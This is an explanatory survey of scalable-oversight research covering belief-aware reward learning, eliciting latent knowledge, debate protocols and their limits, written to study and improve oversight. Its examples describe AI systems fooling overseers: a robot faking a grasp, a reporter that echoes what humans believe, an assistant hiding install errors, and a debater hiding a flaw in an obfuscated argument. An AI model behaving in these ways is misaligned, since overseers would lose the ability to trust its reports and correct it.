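Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, build their framework on features. They start from trajectories, which are full records of what an agent did and what happened. For each trajectory τ, a function λ, which they call the ontology, lists the features that are truly present. A feature belief function ε lists the features the overseer thinks are present. A reward object *w* holds the value the overseer gives to each feature. Multiplying each feature by its value and adding up gives two evaluations:

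$$G(\tau) = w \cdot \lambda(\tau), \qquad G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = w \cdot \varepsilon(\tau)$$

*G* is how the overseer would evaluate the trajectory if they knew the facts, and *G*<sub>obs</sub> is the evaluation their feedback expresses. Both use the same *w*, so the overseer is wrong only about the facts.

The robot hand makes a small example of these definitions. Take two features, "grasped" and "near", with values *w*<sub>g</sub> and *w*<sub>n</sub>. With a single camera, a hand in front of the ball looks like a hand holding it:

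| Clip | Features truly present | Features the overseer sees | True evaluation | Evaluation behind the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand holds the ball | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | *w*<sub>g</sub> + *w*<sub>n</sub> | *w*<sub>g</sub> + *w*<sub>n</sub> |
| Hand is in front of the ball | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | *w*<sub>n</sub> | *w*<sub>g</sub> + *w*<sub>n</sub> |
| Hand is away from the ball | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

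Suppose the overseer's choices imply that the two clips with the hand at the ball are equally good, and that both are better than the third by 1. Comparisons show only differences in score, but the third clip has no features, so it scores 0 whatever the overseer's values are, and the other two each score 1. The algorithm can conclude only that *w*<sub>g</sub> + *w*<sub>n</sub> = 1.

Three people with different values could have given this feedback. One has values (1, 0) and wants the ball grasped, so the hand in front is worth 0. Another has values (0, 1) and only wants the hand near the ball, so the hand in front is worth 1, as much as a real grasp. A third has values (−1, 2) and would prefer the hand to stay close without touching, so the hand in front is worth 2. No number of additional comparisons from the same camera would distinguish them. Ordinary RLHF would still assign the hand in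 front a value of 1, because it treats *G*<sub>obs</sub> as the truth.

### What the feedback leaves open

Lang and Forré describe this remaining uncertainty for any set of trajectories. If two reward objects differ by *v*, they lead to the same feedback exactly when *v* · ε(τ) is zero for every trajectory, because the difference then has no effect under the overseer's beliefs. But their true evaluations differ by *v* · λ(τ), which may not be zero.

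Let Λ be the operation that turns a reward object into its true evaluations, and *E* the operation that turns it into the evaluations behind the feedback. Let *V* be the space of valid reward objects, meaning those that the overseer might have. The reward objects that *E* sends to zero form its kernel, written ker *E*. The true evaluations compatible with the feedback are then the correct one plus any member of

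$$\Lambda(V \cap \ker E)$$

Valid reward objects that make no difference to feedback may still change the true evaluation. Lang and Forré call the set of these changes the ambiguity.

With one camera, *E* sends a reward object to zero exactly when *w*<sub>g</sub> + *w*<sub>n</sub> = 0, so its kernel consists of the multiples of (1, −1). Applying Λ to (1, −1) gives 0 for the real grasp, −1 for the hand in front, and 0 for the hand away. The feedback therefore determines the values of the real grasp and the hand away, but the hand in front could have any value.

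The ambiguity vanishes if

$$V \cap \ker E \subseteq \ker \Lambda$$

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if any change in the overseer's values that would leave the feedback the same would also leave the true evaluations the same. They prove that when the model is complete, the feedback determines the true evaluation of every trajectory.

A side camera makes the robot example complete. The overseer now sees (0, 1) when the hand is in front of the ball, so that clip's score is *w*<sub>n</sub>. This score and the score for the real grasp together give both values, and only the reward object (0, 0) leads to all-zero feedback.

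The same definitions allow other remedies. Suppose the overseer has one camera but also rates a clip in which an open hand rests beside the ball in plain view. The overseer correctly sees (0, 1), and the score reveals *w*<sub>n</sub>. This is also the true value of holding the hand in front of the ball, so the algorithm can learn it even though the trick still fools the overseer. One camera is also enough if engineers are sure beforehand that nearness has no value in itself, because *V* then contains only reward objects of the form (*w*<sub>g</sub>, 0).

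Completeness doesn't require the overseer's beliefs to be accurate. An overseer might always mistake a real grasp for a hand merely held in front of the object, and vice versa. Ordinary RLHF would then teach the robot to fake the grasp. But an algorithm with the right model of the overseer's beliefs can swap the scores back without losing information, because the overseer still distinguishes the two clips. With only one camera, both clips look the same to the overseer, so no correction can separate them.

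### Slightly wrong belief models

A belief model can meet the yes-or-no condition of completeness so narrowly that the model is useless in practice. Suppose the single camera gives faint clues, and the overseer is 95% sure of a grasp when the hand is in front. The believed features are then (0.95, 1) instead of (1, 1), and the model is complete. For someone who values only grasping, the two clips differ in score by 0.05. With β at 1, that person prefers the real grasp 51.2% of the time, and an algorithm would need about 6,400 comparisons to distinguish this from an even split with reasonable confidence.

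An error in the belief model does even more harm. If the engineer assumes that the overseer is 90% sure, the algorithm divides the difference of 0.05 by 0.10 and gives grasping a value of 0.5. Since the values of grasping and nearness add up to 1, nearness also gets 0.5, and so does the hand in front, whose true value is 0.

Lang and colleagues proved in 2024 that if the ambiguity is zero, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. Their bound contains a factor that grows as the model gets closer to being incomplete, as it does in the example with faint clues.

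They also tried out belief-aware learning on a simulated person with known beliefs. The assistant had to install either NumPy or CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its chips. They compared ordinary RLHF with a version that used the person's actual beliefs:

| Software, and what the person believes if the log doesn't mention it | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with the belief model |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA: 50% likely that the assistant hid a failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
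| CUDA: 90% likely that the assistant hid a failure | Installs with normal logging | Skips the installation (best) |
| NumPy: 90% likely that the installation worked | Skips the installation | Installs with normal logging (best) |
| NumPy: 10% likely that the installation worked | Installs with verbose logging | Installs with normal logging (best) |

The belief model led to the best behavior in three of the four cases. It failed in one of the two CUDA cases because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the feedback reveals only an average value for those two outcomes. The other CUDA case has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the method's success there to luck. The theory predicts no ambiguity in the two NumPy cases, and the method worked in both. All four problems are tiny, and the researchers knew exactly what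 the simulated person believed because they had programmed those beliefs.

### Covering an unknown belief model

Nobody can write down the exact features and beliefs of a real overseer. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes changing the formula that links scores to choices to account for what annotators know and how well they judge. Lang and Forré instead ask how inaccurate a belief model can be and still lead to the right values.

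Their answer is a relation they call covering. Let the overseer's real model consist of Λ and *E*, and let the engineer's substitute, which may have entirely different features, consist of Λ̂ and *Ê*. The substitute covers the real model if every valid reward object *w* has a counterpart *ŵ* in the substitute with

$$\hat{\Lambda}\hat{w} = \Lambda w \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{E}\hat{w} = E w$$

The counterpart has to give the same true evaluations and the same feedback on every trajectory. Covering guarantees that at least one *ŵ* explains the feedback and gives the true evaluations. If the substitute is also complete, every other *ŵ* that explains the feedback gives those same evaluations, so the algorithm can find any such *ŵ* and compute the evaluations as Λ̂*ŵ*.

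A linear translation between the two sets of features is one way to get covering. Suppose an engineer describes the robot clips with the features "near and gripping" and "near but not gripping". A real grasp is (1, 0) and a hand in front is (0, 1). To recover the overseer's features, read "grasped" directly from the first number and get "near" by adding the two. In general, covering holds if a single matrix Φ translates both the true features and the believed ones,

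$$\lambda(\tau) = \Phi\hat{\lambda}(\tau), \qquad \varepsilon(\tau) = \Phi\hat{\varepsilon}(\tau)$$

and the translated reward objects are valid in the substitute. The engineer doesn't need to know Φ. If it exists, fitting *ŵ* to the feedback is enough.

A linear map can't always translate a model's features into the overseer's concepts. Suppose the overseer cares whether both doors of an airlock are open at once. If the model's only features are "inner door open" and "outer door open", no weighted sum of them can represent this. The sum must be 0 when only one door is open, so both weights must be 0, but then the sum is also 0 when both doors are open. Adding "both doors open" as a third feature solves the problem.

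Adding features can destroy completeness. In the extreme case, a substitute has one feature for each trajectory's true value and another for its apparent value. It covers every possible overseer, including one whose feedback has no connection to the truth, so no amount of feedback reveals anything about the true values. A useful substitute needs enough features to translate the overseer's concepts, but it must also limit the ways the overseer's feedback can differ from what the overseer wants.

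### Building the model from a foundation model

Lang and Forré suggest that such features could come from foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. When a foundation model processes the record of a trajectory, it computes long lists of internal numbers, called representations, which may encode many of the concepts people use.

The proposal needs two representations of each trajectory. One describes what really happened and serves as λ̂. The other serves as ε̂ and comes from a model that researchers have adapted to mimic the overseer's beliefs. An algorithm fits weights to the mimicking representation until they explain the overseer's feedback, then applies the same weights to the accurate representation to get a reward for training. In the example of the hand in front of the ball, only the mimicking representation would encode the grasp that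 the overseer believes happened. Because the method reads representations directly, it doesn't rely on the model to report hidden facts honestly.

Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary, and its assumptions are untested. It assumes that people's values are linear in the features. This is false for someone who cares about neat code only when the program works, unless the representation has a feature for the combination. The proposal also assumes that the same linear translation works for both representations. If "grasped" corresponds to one pattern of numbers in the accurate model and another in the mimicking model, weights fitted to the mimicking model will be wrong for the accurate one.

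The mimicking model also has to reproduce people's actual mistakes. Researchers could ask people what they think happened in runs where the truth is known, and adapt the model to give the same answers. But the method is meant for tasks that are too hard for people to judge. Researchers may not know the truth in those tasks either, and the mistakes people make on easier tasks may follow a different pattern.

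All of this assumes the algorithm has an accurate account of what the agent did. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a learner that infers hidden parts of the situation from incomplete records, using a learned model of how the world changes. Errors in that model cause errors in the learner's beliefs, then in the features it computes for each trajectory, and finally in the reward. The paper bounds the total error from the learner's uncertainty about the world, but the overseer's mistakes are a further source of error.

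### Experiments with people and language-model judges

People's feedback also depends on beliefs unrelated to what they saw. A person might have to choose between two videos of a self-driving car, one on a short road along a cliff and the other on a longer, safer road. The cliff road is better if the car will always drive well, but much worse if it sometimes swerves. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether such expectations change people's choices. Some participants first watched a video of the car driving safely, others watched it crash, and a third group watched neither. All then compared pairs of clips that showed only legal driving, one faster and the other more cautious.

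Participants who had seen the crash favored cautious driving slightly more than those who had seen the safe video, but neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The researchers analyzed 46 people per group, after excluding many for failing attention checks, and used only answers given with very high confidence. The result is therefore good evidence that such beliefs can affect feedback, but weak evidence about how much they do in ordinary data collection.

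In a simulation, Dandekar and colleagues then varied how often an agent moved at random and how often the simulated rater thought it did. Accurate beliefs usually produced better agents, but not always. An agent that never moved at random earned 7.92 points when the rater knew this, and 3.47 when the rater thought half its moves were random. For an agent that did move at random half the time, the correct belief again gave the best result. But when the true rate was 10%, a rater who wrongly thought the agent never moved at random produced a better agent (3.11 points) than one who had the rate right (1.47). A belief model that covers only what the overseer thinks the agent did would miss the effect of how often the overseer thinks the agent moves at random.

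Giving the overseer a better view is a more direct remedy and has stronger experimental support, though the evidence comes from AI judges. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had language models look for errors in other models' answers and varied what these judges could see. In one case, a user had asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that its sources did not allow an estimate, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate attempts. The same judge caught the error when it could also see the sources.

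A better judge did not make up for missing information. On a benchmark that tests whether claims match a source document, three judges whose prices differed at least tenfold had balanced accuracies of 0.565 to 0.587 (0.5 is chance) without the source. With the source, they reached 0.775 to 0.795.

Kumar and colleagues also let a system revise its answers in response to the judge's complaints. On a test of following instructions, the system's first answers met 84% of the requirements. After feedback from a judge that could not see the task, its revised answers met 70%. Answers revised without any feedback met 87%, and answers revised using a correct list of failures met 90%. Feedback from a judge that saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements lowered the score nearly as much. On arithmetic problems, the loss was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the numerical predictions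 that the researchers derived from their theory failed, so their measurements are more useful than their explanation.

The judges found 98% as many errors with the most relevant 11% of a source document as with the whole document. But extra material could make their judgments worse. When judges of news summaries saw a correct reference summary beside the original article, they lost 82% of the precision that the article had given them, meaning that far more of their complaints were mistaken. An article has many acceptable summaries, so a difference from one of them isn't an error.

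## Can feedback alone train a system to report what it knows?

An overseer who can't see what an AI system did could ask it. But people would have to train the system to answer, and they can reward only answers they can judge.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) call this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), in an Alignment Research Center report of the same name. Latent knowledge is knowledge hidden from the person who asks. A system "knows" something in this sense if it uses that information to make its predictions, whether or not it is conscious.

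### The diamond and the camera

Their example is an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's many devices. Its core is a predictor, a network that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions that lead to videos people rate highly. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge only the video. If a sequence of actions lets a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and take the real one, people will rate the video highly.

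More cameras would help, but a capable enough system might find plans that fool those too. To predict correctly that the camera will show a diamond after the theft, though, the predictor has to represent the trick somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a second component, the reporter, which reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer and hope it is also right in hard ones.

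Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. One, a direct translator, converts the predictor's information into human concepts and answers from that. The other, a human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
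| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it behind a fake picture | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data contain only cases that people can judge, like the top two rows, so both reporters get perfect scores. If people mislabel even a few cases, the human simulator scores higher, because it reproduces their mistakes.

### Better training data

Christiano and colleagues propose a training method and then look for any plausible case in which it fails. They reject the method if they find even one such case, because they want a method that keeps working when AI systems become far more capable than people.

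One idea is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the results. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could find, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who thinks of three others will see nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates the observer will answer incorrectly. But a reporter could imitate an ideally careful person who checks for all 100 flaws. That reporter would answer every training question correctly and still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

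AI assistants could teach people that physics. However, discovering regularities by training a network may take far fewer resources than discovering them through research that people can follow, so the predictor would still use regularities that people hadn't learned. People could also adopt whatever model of the world predicts the videos best. That model may not include the concepts "diamond" or "thief", so they could predict every video and still not know whether the diamond was there. This is an ontology mismatch, a difference between the concepts that two parties use to describe the world.

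### Two models of the same world

To state the mismatch exactly, let *S* be the set of histories a person can conceive of, *P* the probability the person assigns to each, and *O* the function from each history to the video it would produce. The AI system has its own versions, *S*′, *P*′ and *O*′. The person may think in terms of solid objects and the system in terms of atoms, but *O* and *O*′ both output videos. An honest reporter needs a translation *c* from *S*′ to *S*, which plays the same role as a refinement map between a circuit and its reference model.

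A human simulator gets from *S*′ to *S* by another route:

$$c^*(s') = P(s \mid O(s) = O'(s'))$$

*c*\* takes the system's history *s*′, computes the video that this history would produce, and infers what a person would believe after watching it. Suppose the person initially assigns a 98.9% chance to the diamond staying, 1% to a thief taking it in plain view, and 0.1% to a thief taking it behind a fake picture. A video of the diamond rules out the visible theft, which raises the person's probability that the diamond is there to 98.9/99, or 99.9%. If *s*′ contains the fake picture, *c* gives "stolen" while *c*\* gives "99.9% likely to be there".

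The correct translation may also be harder to learn. The complexity of *c* depends on the predictor, while that of *c*\* depends mainly on the human's model, which doesn't grow with the predictor. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, *c* can find the diamond by searching those points. If the predictor works with physical fields instead, *c* has to build atoms from fields, molecules from atoms, and solid objects from molecules. A training process that favors simple functions could then produce the simulator.

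This comparison could also have the opposite result. Both models describe the same world, so a system that has *c* can derive much of the human's model from its own. If the system needs a model of humans anyway, learning *c* may add little to what it has to learn.

Even the correct translation loses detail. If the system tracks bacteria and the person has only the concept "sick", an honest answer can't mention bacteria. This loss may be tolerable, because things people can't describe usually harm them through effects they can describe, such as a cough. But people would have to ask about those effects before they approved a plan.

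### The impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses causal influence diagrams to state the problem. These are networks of variables in which arrows show what affects what, with separate symbols for facts, decisions and scores. In the diagram of the vault, the diamond's location affects the video. The agent sees the video and a question, and gives an answer. An evaluator also forms a judgment, and the agent scores 1 if its answer matches that judgment and 0 if it doesn't. No arrow runs directly from the diamond's location to the score, because the developers can't see the diamond itself.

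The paper calls an answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if the agent considers it the most probable answer. If a football referee believes a linesman's mistaken report and rules accordingly, the ruling is honest but not truthful.

The theorem has four premises:

1. The training score rewards agreement with the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator is right in every situation used for training.
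3. The evaluator is wrong in at least one situation outside training, where the agent's own information points to the right answer.
4. The training strategy is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training, meaning that for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

The proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and giving the evaluator's answer. The evaluator is always right during training, so both goals lead to the same answers. An agent that aims to match the evaluator therefore performs optimally in training, and the training strategy may produce such an agent. Outside training, when the evaluator is wrong, that agent gives the wrong answer despite having better information. The theorem shows that the strategy is not guaranteed to produce an honest agent, even with perfect training feedback.

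If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every optimal agent is dishonest. Occasional random mistakes do less damage, since the agent's best guess about the evaluator's answer is still the truth.

The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it would hold whether dishonest agents were rare or common. It also covers only feedback based on behavior. Two agents that give identical answers get identical scores, but a method that inspects their internals or prefers the simpler network may still choose between them. Real training algorithms do favor some solutions over others, but developers can't rely on that unless they know the algorithm favors honest ones.

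The proof relies mainly on the indifference premise. If training can produce any optimal agent, the proof only has to show that one such agent is dishonest. A solution therefore has to break a premise, for example by using more than behavior or by giving the evaluator enough information to be right in every situation. The theorem also assumes that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, so it doesn't cover ontology mismatch.

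The paper also proves a positive result. In suitable environments, if an agent's observations determine the right answer and the agent is capable enough, its best guess will always be correct. Honest and truthful behavior are then the same, so developers can reward honesty by rewarding true answers, without access to the agent's beliefs. Less capable agents have the same incentive, since an agent rewarded for true answers does best by giving the answer it considers most likely. But developers can reward true answers only where they can tell which answers are true.

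### Contrived translations

A reporter could translate the predictor's internal numbers and still translate them wrongly. Training favors an interpretation of those numbers that fits the teachers' answers, and a large network allows many such interpretations. Suppose a predictor has a billion on-off values that have nothing to do with the diamond and behave like coin tosses. About 950 of them will match any given list of 20 yes-or-no answers by chance. A reporter that used one of those values to answer questions about the diamond would match all 20 of the teachers' answers in training, then answer new questions at random.

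More data would eliminate these accidents, but a more flexible reporter could fit the additional data by predicting what the teachers would say and then constructing an interpretation that makes their answer true. This is possible in principle because Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. Making the teachers' answers true is therefore a weak requirement, and "diamond" also has to refer to whatever part of the predictor tracks diamonds.

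One proposed remedy is to train the reporter on the judgments of interpretability researchers who have studied the relevant part of the network, and to track each concept from when it first appears in training. Training would then favor a reporter that follows the predictor's structure, but the reporter would also learn any systematic errors those researchers make.

### Can a program match the concepts automatically?

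Researchers also disagree about whether any automatic method could find the right translation from a limited set of easy cases. The argument against it starts by supposing that such a method exists and is guaranteed never to answer "yes" when the truth is "no", and to correctly answer "yes" in at least one case beyond those that people can label. People could add the new case to the training data and run the method again. If they could always repeat this, the method would eventually extend the concept to every possible case.

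That seems too good to be true. If an operation turned a dog into its exact mirror image, every organ would look normal, but the dog would starve because the molecules in its food would have the wrong handedness for its body. Is the dog healthy? Turning a diamond into its mirror image would make no difference to its owner. To know which changes matter, a program would apparently have to know what people want from dogs and diamonds, and answers to simple factual questions don't contain that information.

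One objection is that repetition can't create information. More rounds can't settle a case that the original data leave open, and one round could in principle have been enough for the rest. The process could also keep growing without covering everything. For instance, a text classifier could learn nothing in each round except to ignore one more blank space at the end of a document. A guarantee of no errors is also unrealistic. If each round adds one case with an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all the labels are right after 1,000 rounds is 37%.

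These objections defeat the argument as a proof of impossibility, but they don't explain how a program would detect where a concept stops applying. A more modest reporter could answer "unclear" in strange cases, and the system could choose only plans that get a clear "yes". The reporter would still have to recognize that the mirror-image dog is a strange case and that a dog facing the other way is not.

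### Making the simulator harder to learn

Christiano and colleagues also considered changing the training process so that it prefers the direct translator even when both reporters give the same answers. They found a possible way around each preference:

| Training prefers reporters that | Why this could favor the translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Are simple | The simulator needs a whole model of human beliefs | A very large predictor makes translation complicated |
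| Compute quickly | The translator can reuse the predictor's work | Imitating human reasoning may be cheap in the training cases |
| Use early stages of the prediction | The predictor can establish the theft before it completes the video | It may establish that people will be fooled before it establishes the theft |
| Work with only one predictor | Translation depends on that predictor's details | A simulator can include a check that makes it fail with any other predictor |
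| Are consistent across similar cases | The simulator changes its answer when a trick becomes barely visible | A reporter can choose answers that look consistent |

They were most hopeful about speed, because some set of training cases might be hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage.

### Looking at reasons instead of answers

Another approach uses the predictor's internals without translating every concept. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding the normal reason why the predicted video shows a diamond in cases without tampering. A program then checks whether the same reason applies to a new input. Normally the video shows a diamond because there is one in front of the camera, but with the fake picture it shows the same thing for a different reason.

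This breaks the indifference premise, since two systems can give identical answers for different reasons. It requires finding and stating explanations for what a large network does, which is a hard problem. It could also raise false alarms, because a new but harmless cause would look abnormal too.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would estimate the probability of statements given a fixed body of data. The proposal relies on writing the training data so that they distinguish "the guard wrote that the diamond is safe" from "the diamond is safe". Most of what people write would be entered as a record that someone made a claim. Training would then require the system to consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation of why the person made it. An overseer could ask whether the diamond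 is safe instead of asking what a guard would say.

This works only if the system learns to interpret the factual wording as a claim about the world. Bengio and colleagues expect it to, because one fact can explain what many sources say, but they treat this as an assumption that needs testing. They also acknowledge that their design does not fully solve ELK, since a network might hold information that it can't express in statements.

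Part of their design is a consistency requirement. The system can estimate the probability of *X* directly, or it can average over possible explanations *z*, and the two results should agree:

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

Suppose a system gives a 10% chance that someone tampered with the camera. It gives the diamond a 20% chance of being there if someone did, and a 100% chance if no one did. Together, these imply a 92% chance that the diamond is there (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1), so if the system answers "99%" when asked directly, its answers are inconsistent. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether current frontier models are consistent in this way without special training, when they must infer the explanation from evidence. Passing such a test would not establish honesty, because a person fooled by the fake picture can have perfectly consistent beliefs, and so can a simulation of that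 person.

### Experiments on elicitation

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) compares ways of getting suppressed facts out of language models, including prompts, further training for honesty, and steering, which alters a model's internal numerical values as it runs. The experiment is practical because the researchers already know the facts and can score the answers, but it doesn't show how the same methods would perform on questions that nobody can check.

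Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, address the two-reporter problem more directly. They label each training example with a description of the evaluator's weaknesses. After training, they give the model a label describing a better evaluator than any it has encountered, hoping it will answer as that evaluator would want.

In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer always earned 1 point. Approving one earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how easily the simulated evaluator was swayed. A label indicated how easily that was, and at test time it described an evaluator who could not be swayed.

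| Training | False approvals | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Labels in random order | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages combine two different outcomes. In six of the nine runs with correct labels, the system learned to follow the labels, while in the other three it kept approving wrong answers.

In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model only on politically slanted writing, labeled by its slant, and then asked for unbiased writing. An AI judge rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented only part of the decline.

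The arithmetic task was also easier than the vault case. Whenever approving a wrong answer earned less than 1 point, the model scored higher by telling the truth, so some of its training feedback already rewarded honesty over flattery. The model only had to extend that pattern to a stricter label. In the vault case, none of the available evaluators can detect the fake picture, so training would not reward the model for reporting it under any label.

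## Do debate and task decomposition close the gap?

Debate and task decomposition are meant to help people judge claims that are too complex to check directly, by reducing those claims to smaller ones that people can check.

### From a complex claim to a checkable one

Recursive decomposition splits a claim into subclaims that together would establish it, and keeps splitting them until a person or a weaker AI model can check each piece. Ten subclaims per split and six levels of splitting produce a million final pieces, too many to check. Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, follows only one branch. One AI system defends an answer, an opponent picks the subclaim it considers wrong, and they repeat this until they reach a piece that the judge can settle.

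*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of a system that submits a large change to a program. An opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes a step that calls a software library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the installed version differs from the documented one. The judge can then settle the debate by looking up a version number.

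Subclaims in a debate resemble the intermediate models in a hardware proof. But engineers prove every step between those models, while a debate checks only one branch of subclaims and relies on the opponent to choose the right one.

In the software example, the judge has all the concepts needed to state the decisive fact and only needs to know where to look. Irving and his coauthors proved that two perfect debaters could, in principle, lead a judge with little computing power to the right answer on any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Their debaters have unlimited computing power, so they can always find the flaw in a false argument, which real debaters may not be able to do.

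### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They found the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can often make an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, and they had no remedy for it.

Suppose two debaters are asked whether a number with hundreds of digits is prime, and it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater says it is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. To find out which, the honest debater would have to factor the number, and no known method does that fast enough. If it guesses a range, the dishonest debater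 splits that range into ten smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. After six rounds of guessing, the honest debater has a one in a million chance of having picked the right range every time.

The judge has the concepts to understand every claim in this debate and could check any proposed factor by division, but neither debater can find the fact that would settle the question.

An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoids the problem by requiring debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater can then win efficiently, but loses the main advantage of recursion, that most of the argument never has to be written.

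### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate, which researchers first published in June 2025, keeps the recursion but no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. It works as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
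3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims. It can also say how they are related, for example that exactly one of them is false.
4. A random draw from these probabilities labels each subclaim true or false, and a fixed rule determines whether the main claim would follow. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
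5. The prover chooses a subclaim to split next, ideally the one where the estimator's probability is furthest from the truth.
6. At the bottom, the human judge rules on the remaining subclaim, and the prover gains or loses the difference between the ruling and the estimator's probability.

The estimator always loses what the prover gains. The possible gains grow each round, so a prover that catches the estimator in a late mistake makes up for its own earlier losses.

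In the prime number example, the estimator can give the whole claim a probability of 0% while giving each range a 90% chance of containing no factor and holding that exactly one range contains a factor. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from step 4. Suppose the judge could check a whole range directly. If the prover challenges 90% as too low for some range, it gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the other, so it averages zero. To gain on average, it would have to know more than the estimator about where the factor is.

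### Stable and unstable arguments

The same tactic can hurt an honest prover. An estimator could express slight doubt about every step of a correct argument and conclude that the whole argument fails. The protocol therefore works well only for stable arguments, in which small errors about the subclaims have a small effect on the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being labeled wrongly,

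$$P(\text{wrong conclusion}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

This has to hold no matter how the errors are related. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug are favorable, the claim that most studies find that it works has a ρ of 4, because a quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it.

For a small illustration, take two correct arguments with ten true subclaims each. In one, the subclaims are ten measurements, any six of which would be enough to support the conclusion. In the other, they are ten steps of a derivation, all of which have to be right. Suppose the designers set ρ to 2 and allow a single split. A truthful prover then earns 0.25 from an honest estimator. A dishonest estimator says instead that the conclusion is certainly false and spreads its doubt evenly over the subclaims:

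| | Any six of ten are enough | All ten are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Subclaims that must fail to defeat the conclusion | 5 | 1 |
| Smallest ρ for which the argument is stable | 2 | 10 |
| Probability the estimator can give each subclaim | 50% | 90% |
| Prover's gain when the judge confirms one | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With the measurements, the estimator loses 0.5 instead of 0.25 if it lies, so it does better by being honest. With the derivation, it loses only 0.1 if it lies. The prover is right but scores no higher than a prover that is right 40% of the time could score against a good estimator, so its score does not show that it can be trusted.

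The protocol's safety doesn't depend on stability. However a prover splits its claims, there is an estimator with moderately more computing power whose probabilities the prover cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth. Against that estimator, the prover's score is limited by how often its original answers are right. Instability makes the protocol less useful because it can lead to correct arguments being rejected, but it doesn't help a dishonest prover win.

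The designers could set ρ to 10 and accept the derivation, but training would then take many more debates. The number needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of levels. With six levels, that is about 4,000 debates for a ρ of 4 and a million for a ρ of 10. The July 2026 version of the paper also corrects the definition of stability, because the main theorem did not hold under the original one.

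The proof shows that a good estimator exists but gives no practical way to build one, because the procedure in the proof requires the true answers. Training would have to find the estimator some other way. The bound on the estimator's size also grows more than eightfold with each subclaim added to a split.

The theorem treats the human judge's rulings as correct by definition. If the last subclaim is "the diamond is in the room" and the fake picture in the vault fools the judge, the protocol rewards the prover for saying the diamond is there. The prover has to break its claim into facts the judge gets right, and the theorem does not guarantee that such facts exist.

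### Rewinding a single system

Debate assumes that the two systems are equally able and that one of them argues for the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes these assumptions by having a checker question a single untrusted system. This method can't work efficiently for every task. If the result depends on each of a million human judgments, the checker has to verify all of them.

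Chen and colleagues therefore consider robust computations, whose results stay the same if a small fraction of the judgments change. If the system reports a wrong result, more than that fraction of the judgments it claims to have used must be wrong, and a random sample will probably include one. When the fraction is 30%, the chance that 76 random checks all miss the wrong judgments is 0.7<sup>76</sup>, or about two in a trillion. They argue that results based on human judgment ought to be robust anyway, because people make mistakes, and suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer.

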